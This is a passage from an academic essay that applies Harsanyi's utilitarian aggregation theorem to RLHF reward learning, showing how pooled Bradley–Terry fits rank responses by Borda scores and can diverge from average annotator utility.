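The argument depends heavily on the assumption that he can extend his ranking. Suppose he maximises expected total welfare. Both people are indifferent between y and a coin flip that gives them 16 each on heads and nothing on tails. He prefers the flip, because its expected total is 16 and y's is 8, so he violates Pareto indifference. Fleurbaey and Mongin don't think any utilitarian would defend giving up the conditions. Yet under their other assumptions the extension exists exactly when welfare and utility coincide, so anyone who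 doubts that they coincide can doubt the extension too. Still, the argument moves the dispute from the meaning of "welfare" to the more tractable question of whether a utilitarian may overrule everyone's attitude to risks with their own lives.

### Where equal weights could come from

Greaves points out that even if each person's utility rises linearly with her welfare, the theorem supports only weighted utilitarianism, because the separate utility scales have no common unit.

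In the four-response example, the planner with weights 2 and 1 could double person 1's utilities and describe the same ranking as an unweighted sum. A planner who favoured person 2 could do the same with person 2's utilities. So "equal weights" has no meaning without a way to compare one person's unit of utility with another's.

Commentators disagree about whether the theorem already contains interpersonal comparisons. Broome thought it presupposes them, because the planner ranks every pair of lotteries, including pairs where one person gains and another loses. Richard Jeffrey took the opposite view, that we can derive comparisons from a social ranking we already judge to be fair. Harsanyi's position was in between. He thought a planner who satisfies the premises must act as if she compared people's utilities, much as a rational gambler acts as if she assigned probabilities. Gustafsson and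 Kowalczyk side with him. They hold that the weights express how the planner values people's gains, and that Harsanyi's premises don't imply that the goods of different lives share a unit. If they are right, the planner can't use the weights to defend her ranking, since she derived them from it.

One way forward is to add a principle of impartiality: if two outcomes differ only in who has which level of welfare, they are equally good. Let U₁ and U₂ be the two people's utilities as functions of welfare, with the weights already multiplied in. Swapping levels s and t between the two people must make no difference, so

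U₁(s) + U₂(t) = U₁(t) + U₂(s)

which rearranges to U₁(s) − U₁(t) = U₂(s) − U₂(t). Moving from level t to level s therefore adds the same amount whoever makes the move. For this we have to be able to say that person 1 is as well off in one situation as person 2 is in another, though not by how much either is better off than someone else.

Mongin's multi-profile theorem, with its symmetry condition, also gives equal weights. The crucial step in the proof is that the planner's ranking of two responses depends only on the utilities they give people. If one response gives two people utilities of (1,0) and another gives them (0,1), the planner's ranking of the two is the same whatever the responses are and whatever else the people want.

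In Harsanyi's original setting, a change in person 1's weight can offset any rescaling of her utilities, but under Mongin's rule the weights are fixed. If we restate person 1's utilities on a scale from 0 to 10, response a scores 10 and response b scores 1, so they no longer tie, even though her preferences haven't changed. Applying the rule means treating the size of the numbers as information about people, so somebody has to choose the right scales first.

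Mongin shows that once only the lists matter, the planner's independence axiom is equivalent to a condition about measurement. Her ranking must stay the same if we multiply everyone's utilities by one common factor or add a separate constant to each person's. She can therefore compare people's gains, but not their levels. We could also require the ranking to stay the same when we rescale each person's utilities *separately*. Given strong Pareto and the requirement that each comparison depend only on the two options concerned, one person's strict preferences would then always prevail, which is a form of Arrow's impossibility theorem. A planner who wants to avoid dictatorship therefore needs some way to compare people's units.

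### The impartial observer

The observer in Harsanyi's impartial-observer theorem chooses as if she had an equal chance of being each member of society. She imagines having each person's tastes, circumstances and share of the benefits. Her preferences satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and when she imagines being a given person, she ranks lotteries as that person does.

Because the observer and person 1 then agree about those lotteries, her utility for being person 1 must be k₁u₁ + c₁, where k₁ is positive and c₁ is a constant. The same goes for person 2. With an even chance of being either of them, her expected utility is

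½(k₁u₁ + c₁) + ½(k₂u₂ + c₂)

k₁ and k₂ can differ even though the chances are equal, because they depend on how she compares being one person with being the other. Suppose she values being person 1 at 0.9 under response a and at 0.1 under c, and values being person 2 at 0.5 under b and at 0.3 under c. Then k₁ is 0.8 and k₂ is 0.2, and her expected utility is 0.4u₁ + 0.1u₂ + 0.2, which gives person 1 four times the weight of person 2.

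This needn't be favouritism, since the observer may think that more is at stake in person 1's life. But a different observer could reverse the numbers and satisfy the same conditions. The equal chances stop an observer from favouring anyone because of who they are, though we have to trust her imagination for the comparison of stakes. We must also accept that morality follows what someone would choose for herself under this kind of ignorance.

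John Rawls later popularized a similar device, the "veil of ignorance", but he did not let the people behind it use probabilities. He had them choose the option whose worst position was best. In the four-response example they would pick d, which gives each person 0.5, over a or b, while Harsanyi's observer with equal stakes is indifferent among the three. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think Rawls had no good reason to exclude probabilities. Even if they are right, Sen's question remains, because the observer's utilities reflect her attitude to the risk of ending up as someone badly off, so the sum need not be a sum of welfare.

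### Diamond's coin flip

Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients with equal claims to it. Response a gives it to person 1, and response b gives it to person 2. A planner who weights them equally is indifferent between a and b. By independence, she is also indifferent between giving the drug to person 1 outright and tossing a coin for it. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives person 2 a chance. He was willing to accept independence for an individual's own choices, but he thought society should also care about how it reaches an outcome.

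Harsanyi replied in a 1975 paper, asking in its subtitle whether welfare economists had "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". He thought they had none, and that people who decide for others should meet higher standards of rationality than they do in their private affairs. In his view, the toss has no value of its own. It may protect against favouritism, but afterwards one patient has the drug and the other doesn't, just as if the hospital had chosen between them.

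Diamond faces a further difficulty once the coin has landed. Suppose it comes up heads, so person 1 should get the drug. If the planner prefers a toss to response a, she now has a reason to toss again, and she will have the same reason after the next toss. She can answer that person 2 has already had a fair chance, so giving person 1 the drug now is different from giving it at the start. This answer is sensible, but it makes the history of the decision part of the outcome. Mongin notes that decision theorists still disagree about whether consistency over time requires independence.

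If an outcome includes how it came about, Diamond's preference for the toss may not violate independence. Greaves states the theorem for outcomes specific enough to settle everything that matters to anyone's well-being. Suppose being passed over without a chance makes person 2 worse off by 0.1. Giving person 1 the drug outright then yields utilities of 1 and −0.1, which add up to 0.9. Either result of a fair toss adds up to 1, so the planner can prefer the toss and keep all of Harsanyi's premises.

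This is probably the best reply a defender of the theorem can give, but if a planner may redescribe outcomes whenever her ranking breaks the axiom, the axiom no longer constrains her. The reply also depends on the unfairness being bad *for person 2*. A planner might think the hospital acted wrongly even though neither patient is worse off for it. She must then rank "person 1 gets the drug after a fair toss" above "person 1 gets the drug by decree", although both patients are indifferent between the two, which violates Pareto indifference.

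### Equal chances and equal results

Diamond wanted people to have equal chances. Other egalitarians care about how equal people are once the uncertainty is over. We can separate these concerns by bringing back response e, which gives both people a utility of 1, and response c, which gives both of them 0:

| Policy | Utilities on heads | Utilities on tails | Equal chances? | Equal results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
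| a for certain | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | No | No |
| Coin flip between a and b | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | Yes | No |
| Coin flip between e and c | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | Yes | Yes |

The expected utilities add up to 1 in every row, so a planner with equal weights is indifferent among all three policies. Diamond would rank the a–b flip above a for certain, which violates independence. Someone who values equal results would rank the e–c flip above the a–b flip, which violates Pareto indifference instead.

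The conflict is stronger when people aren't indifferent. Both people prefer the a–b flip, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5, to a safe policy that gives each 0.49 for certain. But a planner who maximises the expected sum of the square roots of people's utilities chooses the safe policy. It scores 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, while the flip scores 1 however the coin lands. She satisfies the expected-utility axioms and violates the Pareto condition only for prospects, meaning options whose results are still uncertain.

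Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve defend this kind of planner in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, which Greaves cites. The planner would prefer 0.49 each to one person having everything if she knew the coin would land heads, and also if she knew it would land tails, so she doesn't need to know which it will be. People favor the flip only because they don't know who will lose, but she already knows that somebody will.

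In Harsanyi's favor, it seems odd to protect people from a gamble that each of them wants for her own sake. The planner can't say that she is helping whoever loses the toss, because nobody has lost it yet. She has to hold that inequality between people matters enough to justify a policy that gives them both worse prospects. Some egalitarians do hold that, and Greaves accepts that anyone who values equality of well-being in itself has a principled reason to reject Pareto for prospects.

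In Sen's objection, the square root represented each person's attitude to risk, and the planner agreed with people about lotteries. This planner takes a further square root of utilities that already include those attitudes, so she disagrees with people about lotteries. A prioritarian can accept Harsanyi's premises only if individuals' caution about their own welfare matches the degree of priority she gives to the worse off.

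### What the premises still rule out

Even if utility might not be welfare and nothing in the theorem makes people count equally, anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises must rank prospects by a weighted sum of the utility scales defined by people's own choices among lotteries. Mongin suggests using the theorem negatively, to rule out combinations of positions that people might otherwise hold. For example, an economist can't assume expected utility for individuals and society, accept the Pareto conditions for prospects, and then judge the distribution of those same utilities by how the worst off fare.

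The planner also can't count each person's gain for less as the number of people who gain grows. If everyone has equal weight, a gain of 0.001 for each of 2,000 people outweighs a gain of 1 for one person, because the small gains add up to 2. She may think this trade is wrong if the single gain saves someone from serious harm. To avoid it, she has to give that person a higher weight or reconsider the utilities, and any weights she picks will also apply to every other trade among the same people.

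In the college-application example, the low-income students, who are one-fifth of the total, value the Pell Grant response at 1, and the high-income students value the other response at 0.2. The grant response has the larger weighted sum if and only if a low-income student's weight is more than 0.8 times a high-income student's. Harsanyi's premises don't fix that ratio. Average utility sets it at 1, which is a judgment about how to compare the students.

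## Whether annotators' reward functions meet the premises

The college-application example stated each student's utilities, but a developer would have to estimate annotators' utilities. The obvious way is to fit a separate Bradley–Terry reward function to each annotator's comparisons and then add the functions. Harsanyi's theorem is often used to justify adding them. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) appeals to the theorem to support its goal of learning the population's average utility, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites it as the reason to consider only weighted sums.

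Harsanyi's theorem assumes that people rank lotteries by expected utility and that the planner follows their preferences when they all agree. A fitted reward function may not describe such a person, and a trained model may not behave like such a planner.

### Choice noise and lotteries

In one reading of the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator's impression of a response is her utility for it plus a random error, and she picks the response with the better impression. Aouad and colleagues use this reading and assume that everyone's errors have the same spread. In this model, a reward gap measures the size of a utility gap relative to the spread of the annotator's errors.

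Suppose two annotators have the same von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, 1 for response x and 0 for response y. One chooses carefully, with β = 5, and the other carelessly, with β = 1. Their fitted reward gaps are 5 and 1, so a developer who adds the two functions gives the careful annotator five times the weight. Someone who clicks at random gets a flat reward function and no weight at all. Harsanyi's premises allow unequal weights, so this doesn't violate them, but attentiveness seems a poor reason to count one person's welfare for more than another's. (A single reward function fitted to everyone errs the other way. Aouad and colleagues show that, when differences between responses follow a normal distribution, it discounts the annotators who choose most consistently.)

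The scale is also hard to estimate. If an annotator's recorded choices all fit some set of scores, doubling those scores always makes the choices more probable, so no finite scores fit best. With only a few comparisons per person, many annotators will look perfectly consistent. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) represent each person's reward as a set of weights on shared features, which they learn from pooled data. They also cap the overall size of each person's weights. For a perfectly consistent annotator, this cap determines the scale of the fitted reward.

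A developer can instead put everyone on a common scale after fitting. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) scales each stakeholder's feature weights to a Euclidean length of 1 and averages them. It notes that the developer has to choose some common normalisation and could just as well make the weights add up to 1. This choice can change a planner's decisions. Suppose one person weights two features 3 to 4 and another cares only about the first feature. Equal lengths give an average of (0.8, 0.4), while equal totals give (0.71, 0.29). A planner would give up one unit of the first feature for 2.2 units of the second under the first average, but not under the second. Both methods also give the random clicker full weight, because they scale up any pattern that appears in her choices by chance.

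Rescaling can't fix a reward function if the ratios between its reward gaps are wrong. Suppose an annotator picks x over y 73% of the time and y over z 88% of the time. Those win rates correspond to reward gaps of about 1 and 2, so her fitted rewards are 3 for x, 2 for y and 0 for z. A policy that returns x 80% of the time and z otherwise has an expected reward of 2.4, compared with 2 for always returning y. But she may be cautious and give up y only for at least a 90% chance of x, with z otherwise. Her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for y is then 0.9 of the way from z to x, so she prefers y to the policy.

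If every annotator is like her, the sum of their fitted rewards favours a policy that all of them would turn down, which violates the Pareto condition. The sum satisfies the condition for a set of imaginary annotators who maximise expected reward, since any list of numbers defines such a person. A developer could test whether the real annotators resemble them by asking people to choose between y and a gamble on x and z, a question the standard interface doesn't include.

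### Agreement for opposite reasons

Annotators have no reason to disagree about a model's sampling probabilities. But they often judge a response by what would happen if someone acted on it, and they can disagree widely about that.

Two siblings have inherited a house and ask a model how to decide who gets it. Response r advises them to go to court. The result is either X, where sibling 1 wins and the utilities are (1, 0), or Y, where sibling 2 wins and the utilities are (0, 1). Response s advises them to sell the house and split the money, which is worth 0.6 to each. Each sibling is 90% sure of winning, so each expects 0.9 from r and chooses it over s.

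The siblings can't both be right. If the chance of X is p, the expected total from r is p + (1 − p) = 1 for any p, while s gives a total of 1.2. Yet separately fitted reward functions that reproduced the siblings' expectations would give r a total of 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, although no verdict gives them a total of more than 1. The reward functions reflect the siblings' beliefs as well as their tastes, and we can't tell from the comparisons which is which.

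A planner with a single belief about the court could still favour r by giving one sibling more weight. If the planner gives sibling 1 a weight of 0.8 and sibling 2 a weight of 0.2, and shares sibling 1's confidence, r is worth 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.1 = 0.74 and s is worth 0.6. But suppose someone offers a side bet that raises sibling 2's utility by 1 if she wins in court, lowers it by 1 if she loses, and gives sibling 1 an extra 0.1 either way. Both siblings want the bet. The planner thinks sibling 2 will probably lose, so the planner values the bet at 0.8 · 0.1 − 0.2 · 0.8 = −0.08 and has to overrule them. We can construct a bet like this whenever sibling 2 has any weight.

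Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, proved more generally that when people's beliefs differ, a planner who maximises expected utility can respect every unanimous preference only by in effect adopting one person's preferences. In a paper written in 1997 and published in 2016, Mongin attributed the problem to "spurious unanimity", in which people agree on a choice but disagree about the reasons for it.

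One response is to keep the Pareto condition and drop the requirement of a single shared belief. In *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Andrew Critch considers a machine that acts for several people over time and maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities, each calculated from that person's own beliefs. After each observation, the machine must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to it. Sibling 1 had put the chance of the court ruling for him at 90%, and his sister had put it at 10%. If they start with equal weights and the court does rule for him, his weight becomes nine times hers in any later decision. Both would have agreed to this arrangement beforehand, since each expected to gain from it. It still seems harsh to count someone's interests for less because she was bad at forecasting, and the weights are no longer fixed as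 they are in Harsanyi's sum.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2001) instead weakens the Pareto condition, so that unanimity counts only for choices that involve identical beliefs. Under this weaker condition, the planner's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities, and her probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. A planner who weights the siblings equally puts the chance of X at 50% and prefers s. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) makes a similar point, that at least one party to a bet must be wrong, whereas tastes can't be. It accepts a unanimous preference only if some shared belief could justify it for everyone. No shared belief could justify r, because each sibling would need more than a 60% chance of winning.

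Even shared beliefs can mislead if people agree about probabilities only because they have different private information. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this *complementary ignorance*, a term it takes from Mongin and Pivato. Suppose a response recommends a treatment that works only if two test results match. One annotator has seen only the first result and another only the second, so each puts the chance of a match at 50% and thinks the treatment worth trying. If they shared what they had seen, they would learn that the results differ and the treatment won't work.

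Annotators' beliefs about consequences probably matter little when they compare tone and style, but could explain much of what they choose when they compare advice on medicine, law or politics. To apply any of these repairs to such advice, a developer would have to ask annotators about their beliefs separately.

### How training can reverse a unanimous preference

If every annotator prefers one response to another, a planner who satisfies strong Pareto never ranks the preferred response lower, whatever the annotators' reasons. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that standard reward learning can rank it lower. In their model, each response has a known list of features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Freezing a language model's internal representation and training only the final layer produces a reward model of this kind. Each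 annotator's ranking also comes from such a sum, with the annotator's own weights, and the developer sees everyone's complete ranking.

Here is a version of their construction. Two-thirds of the annotators have feature weights (1, 2) and the rest have (−1, 0). There are three main responses, a, b and c, and each has a near-copy whose first feature is lower by 0.01. The near-copy of c, written c′, is also higher by 0.01 on the second feature. I​f the developer fits one set of weights with the Bradley–Terry loss, the result is about (0.46, 0.01):

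| Response | Features | Majority's score | Minority's score | Trained reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 4 | −2 | 0.9 |
| b | (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 0.5 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.004 |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, but the trained reward ranks c higher. Almost all of the loss comes from the disputed comparisons among a, b and c, so the fit puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, where c′ is slightly worse than c. The trained reward is still a weighted sum of the two groups' scores, but the minority's weight is about −0.46 and the majority's is close to zero. The minority's preferences therefore count in reverse, as everyone's do for the planner who wants the opposite of what people want.

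The theorem holds for every strictly convex loss, including the Bradley–Terry loss, and for every convex loss that never falls as the error grows, as long as some score gap gives a lower loss than a tie. Ge and colleagues show that penalising only disagreements with the majority doesn't help either. In this linear setting, any rule that depends only on which response wins each majority vote can reverse a unanimous preference. They do find a rule that never does, which considers only rankings that respect every unanimous comparison and, among those, favours responses that win many majority votes.

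Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the reversal to a limit on the size of the weights and illustrate it with a single annotator. Suppose her feature weights are (0.5, 1) and the responses are x = (1, 0), y = (0, 0) and z = (−0.1, 0.1). She scores them 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so she prefers z to y. If the fitted weights must have length 1, the loss is lowest at about (1, 0.06), which puts z below y. These weights get one comparison between very similar responses wrong but separate x widely from the other two, for a total loss of 1.34. Weights that point in her true direction get all three comparisons right but have a loss of 1.68. With several annotators, disagreement can limit the weights even without an explicit constraint, because large weights greatly increase the loss for annotators whose preferences the fitted reward contradicts.

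Adding separately fitted reward functions avoids the reversal in the table, because both groups score c′ above c, so any sum with positive weights does too. But if the developer caps the length of each annotator's weight vector, every individual function can contain the same mistake about y and z, and the sum will then contain it too.

A reward model that can score each response independently solves the problem, as Halpern and colleagues explain, because the developer can then raise the score of c′ without changing any other comparison. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can return with any less flexible model. In their example, rewards are polynomials of degree d in two features. The majority wants only more of the first feature, and the minority wants only more of the second. The construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, so 14 are enough to make a cubic reward model fail. Two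 of the responses lie close together, at (0, 0) and (δ, δ) for a small δ, and everyone prefers the second.

Hollender and Kraiczy work out which scores would minimise the loss if those two responses coincided, and position the others so that −(first feature) − (second feature) gives those scores. They place d + 1 responses on each of d parallel lines. A polynomial of degree at most d that matches this formula at d + 1 points on a line matches it along the whole line, and the formula itself is the only such polynomial that matches on all d lines and at (0, 0). The trained reward therefore ends up close to one that decreases as either feature increases, although nobody wants less of either. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, when the parameters have a suitable limit.

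These are existence proofs, and neither paper estimates how often real reward models reverse a unanimous preference. Developers often train the representation along with the final layer, which makes the reward more flexible than the linear model. Large groups of annotators also seldom agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy apply their result mainly to training on a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Each principle counts as a voter, and unanimity is much more likely than in a large group of annotators. They also show that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimity when the compared pairs differ in every direction equally often and by the same distance. This condition is idealised, but the result suggests that a developer could reduce the problem by choosing which pairs to show.

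### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

Harsanyi also requires the planner to maximise expected utility. The standard RLHF objective subtracts λ times the KL divergence from the expected reward, and KL divergence isn't linear in probabilities. Suppose responses x and y both have a reward of 0 and the reference policy returns each half the time. The objective is 0 for the even mixture and −0.69λ for a policy that always returns the same response, whether x or y. A planner with this objective violates independence because she prefers a coin flip between x and y to either response, as does the planner who thinks a coin flip is fair.

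But we needn't treat the penalty as part of what the planner values. The usual reasons for imposing it, an unreliable reward model and the risk of collapse, are reasons to restrict the choice of policy. If we replace the penalty with a cap on divergence, the planner can rank all policies by expected utility and pick the best one within the cap. With the same even reference policy and a cap of 0.2, she could return the better response about 80% of the time. The premise concerns how she ranks lotteries, and she can still rank those the cap rules out. The permitted policies also form a convex set, since any mixture of two policies within the cap is also within it.

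### Adding rewards, and avoiding it

Wojtowicz and colleagues give the fullest account of what a developer would do with separate reward functions. They assume that person n's utility for a response is a weighted sum of its features, with weights θₙ. The model faces queries that each offer two responses, and α is the difference between their feature lists. A model with weights θ picks the first response with probability σ(α · θ), where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Relative to choosing at random, person n gains

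Uₙ(θ) = average over queries of (α · θₙ)(σ(α · θ) − ½)

Person n's weights don't depend on the query, so we can take them outside the average:

Uₙ(θ) = θₙ · ψ(θ), where ψ(θ) = average over queries of α(σ(α · θ) − ½)

Wojtowicz and colleagues call ψ the model's *impact*. It measures how much of each feature the model delivers, and the model affects people's welfare only through ψ. Welfare is linear in ψ, although it is a complicated function of θ. They prove that the attainable impacts, including limiting cases, form a convex set with flat sides. Maximising a weighted sum of welfare is then a linear problem, solved by choosing the response with the higher weighted sum of utilities on every query.

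Suppose a model gets two kinds of query equally often. In one, the first response has an extra unit of detail, and in the other it has an extra unit of caution. The attainable impacts fill a square that runs from −¼ to ¼ on each feature. Person A has weights (1.5, 1) on detail and caution, and person B has weights (−1, 1). Their average is (0.25, 1), so the best impact is (¼, ¼). A gains 0.625 and B gains nothing. Doubling B's weights to (−2, 2) changes the average to (−0.25, 1.5), so the model should now choose the less detailed response.

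The sum is easy to maximise once someone has fixed the scales. This framework assumes that utility is linear in impact, which guarantees expected-utility preferences over impacts. Harsanyi's theorem then supports the form of the sum, but it doesn't show that weights estimated from noisy choices are the right ones.

B could also double her weights by exaggerating, so Wojtowicz and colleagues look at methods that give people no reason to misreport. One such method, random dictatorship, picks a person at random and uses her favourite impact. In the example, it gives A and B 0.25 each on average, for a total of 0.5 instead of 0.625.

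Park and colleagues also worry about strategic answers and design payments that make honest reporting worthwhile. They combine separately fitted rewards using a family of rules that satisfy six axioms from social choice theory. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) likewise learns a reward for each party, then compares three objectives: average welfare, the product of people's welfare, and the welfare of the worst-off party. Its error bounds shrink at the same rate for all three as the data grow, so learnability gives a developer no reason to prefer the average. A developer who accepts Harsanyi's premises does have a reason, because they exclude the product and the minimum.

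Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, reject summing people's reward functions because doubling one person's function can change which policy has the highest sum without changing which policy she prefers most. An observer therefore can't learn from her behaviour which scale to use. They propose combining people's rankings of policies instead. Because there are infinitely many policies, they measure how highly a person ranks one by the share of all policies, by volume, that she likes less. One of their rules adds these shares across people. Another lets any group veto a share of the policies proportional to its size.

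For a single prompt, the possible policies are the lotteries over responses. In the college-application example, four-fifths of the students rank the policy that always returns the non-grant response N first, and the rest rank it last. The method scores each policy by adding up the share of other policies it beats for each student, so it selects this one. The grant response has the higher average utility, but with two responses the method ignores how strongly each student prefers one to the other.

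With three responses, the share of lotteries that a policy beats recovers some of that information. If a person's utilities for x, y and z are 1, 0.9 and 0, always returning y beats 90% of the lotteries, which equals her utility for y. But shares don't average the way expected utilities do. For someone with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, always returning y beats half of the lotteries and always returning z beats none, but a coin flip between them beats an eighth rather than a quarter. A planner who ranks policies by the sum of these shares doesn't have to choose a scale for each person, but in general she no longer satisfies Harsanyi's premise that she maximises expected utility.

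## What pooled reward learning maximises

Standard RLHF fits one reward function to all the annotators' pooled comparisons, so the developer never has to choose a rule for combining separate ones. Instead, the fitting formula determines how the annotators' disagreements are resolved. In an idealised setting, the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda scores, which are their average win rates against the responses the developer samples for comparison. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility, and the developer can't tell when it does from pooled comparisons, however many they collect.

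### Why the fit follows Borda scores

This analysis covers a single prompt. For each comparison, the developer draws two responses independently from a distribution μ and asks a random annotator to pick one. The data are unlimited. The reward model can give each response any score, which rules out the reversals of unanimous preferences that Ge and colleagues found.

If p(y over z) is the win rate of y against z, the Borda score of y is

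Borda(y) = Σ μ(z) · p(y over z)

where the sum runs over all responses z, and a comparison of y with itself counts as half a win. The Bradley–Terry fit chooses the rewards r that maximise

Σ μ(y) · μ(z) · p(y over z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))

summed over ordered pairs of responses. Suppose r(y) rises slightly. The slope of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so the term for y's wins against z grows in proportion to p(y over z) · (1 − σ), and the term for its losses shrinks in proportion to (1 − p(y over z)) · σ, with σ taken at r(y) − r(z). The net effect is p(y over z) − σ(r(y) − r(z)). At the best fit these effects cancel out across opponents, so for every response y

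Σ μ(z) · p(y over z) = Σ μ(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is y's Borda score. The right side is the average win rate that the fitted rewards predict for y. The fit therefore reproduces every response's average win rate, but it may get individual pairs wrong.

The ranking result follows from writing the condition as Borda(y) = f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ μ(z) · σ(t − r(z)). The function f is the same for every response, and it is strictly increasing because σ is. One response therefore has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

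This assumes that some finite set of scores fits best, but such a set may not exist if one response always beats another. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on squared scores, which guarantees a unique best fit. They prove that the ranking still follows Borda scores when the developer samples all pairs equally often.

Halpern and colleagues trace the matching condition to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Lester Ford, but they all assumed that a single Bradley–Terry model had generated the win rates. Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues stated the ranking result in 2009 in nearly the form given here. Siththaranjan and colleagues later applied it to RLHF, where the win rates come from people with different utilities.

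That difference matters because a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is not generally a Bradley–Terry model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves this and extends the ranking result to DPO. For both methods, the Borda order applies to the ratio π(y)/π₀(y), the factor by which tuning multiplies a response's probability. So a response with a high Borda score can stay rare after tuning if the reference policy hardly ever produced it.

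### Broad acceptance and strong support

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which everyone always picks the response she values more. Everyone values response c at 2. The other utilities are:

| Share of people | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 |

The average utilities are 6 for a, 2.8 for b and 2 for c. In every pair, a majority prefers the response with the higher average. Yet the Borda scores are 0.57 for a, 0.60 for b and 0.33 for c, so the fitted reward puts b first. If the developer samples the three responses equally often, the best-fitting rewards are about 1.03, 1.17 and 0. They predict the following win rates:

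| Comparison | Actual win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 46% |
| a over c | 60% | 74% |
| b over c | 90% | 76% |

Each response's average is correct, but the predicted probability that a beats b is on the wrong side of one half. Response b scores highly because almost everyone prefers it to c, while 40% of people rank a last. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda favours broad acceptability over deep support.

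When people choose without error, each person's contribution to a response's Borda score is the share of sampled responses she ranks below it. Someone who values a at 10 contributes no more to its score than she would if she valued it at 3.1. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that ignoring the strength of preferences can be an advantage, since it could be dangerous to cater to whichever group has the most extreme ones. But the low-income students in the college-application example also have extreme preferences, and ignoring their strength harms those students.

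Borda also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who favour a claimed to prefer c to b, b's win rate against c would fall from 90% to 30%. b's Borda score would then drop to 0.40, and a would come first.

Critics of Borda have long complained that it selects bland options. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with summaries of three lengths and three equally large groups of users:

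| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Short and long summaries both have an average utility of 1.33, against 1 for medium ones. With β = 1, a medium summary wins 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so it gets the highest fitted reward. The margin is tiny, but a policy that can move far from the reference model will still concentrate on medium summaries. Shirali and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran DPO on an artificial problem with 40 possible responses and three groups. The policy that maximised average utility given its penalty favoured responses near two of the groups' ideal points, whereas DPO favoured responses in the middle.

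### The choice of opponents

A response's Borda score, unlike its average utility, depends on which other responses the developer samples. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half the users value three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4. If the developer samples the first two equally often and the third makes up 2% of the sample, the second response has the highest Borda score. If the third makes up 4%, the first response overtakes the second, because it beats the third more often than the second does. More data would not change this, since the calculation already assumes unlimited comparisons.

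Shirali and colleagues tested how easily real rankings change, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They inferred each political group's utilities from its members' answers. Some change from uniform sampling altered the Borda ranking of the answers for 306 questions, and the top answer for 136. For half of those 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability between answers was enough to change the ranking. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Under uniform sampling, the top Borda answer was each group's second or third choice. "Not at all likely", the first choice of Republicans, had the highest average utility.

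These numbers depend on a model that turns the share of people who chose each answer into utilities, and answering a question about one's own plans isn't much like choosing between two chatbot responses. Still, the numbers suggest that the sensitivity isn't limited to invented examples.

Near-duplicates are a likely source of such shifts in practice. A language model often produces many paraphrases of the same few answers, and each paraphrase adds another response that all the others are compared against. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Procaccia and colleagues that adding a response almost identical to an existing one can substantially change the rewards of unrelated responses. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that are similar to many others. The rewards then depend on how the developer chooses to measure similarity.

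### Majority labels

Developers often ask several annotators about the same pair and keep only the majority's choice as the label. Halpern and colleagues explain that fitting the reward to these labels yields the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majority contests they win. Majority labels turn every win rate into 0 or 1, so if the developer samples opponents equally often, a response's average win rate in the matching condition becomes the share of contests it wins.

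This helps in the example with responses a, b and c, where a wins both of its comparisons and ranks first, as it does on average utility. It makes matters worse with the summaries, because the 50.3% win rate for medium summaries becomes 100%, and the reward model is then trained on what looks like unanimous support.

A developer who keeps the win rates could apply either rule to them, but many other voting rules require more information. If one person ranks three responses b, a, c from best to worst and another ranks them c, a, b, every pair is split evenly. The same is true if their rankings are a, b, c and c, b, a. But response a has no first places in the first case and one in the second, so win rates don't determine how many first places a response has. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that among rules that award points by position in a ranking, Borda is the only one a developer can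 compute from win rates alone.

### Why win rates do not reveal average utility

A different voting rule would not fix the deeper problem. Even with only two responses, Borda, Copeland and simple majority all choose the same one, and it can be the one with lower total utility.

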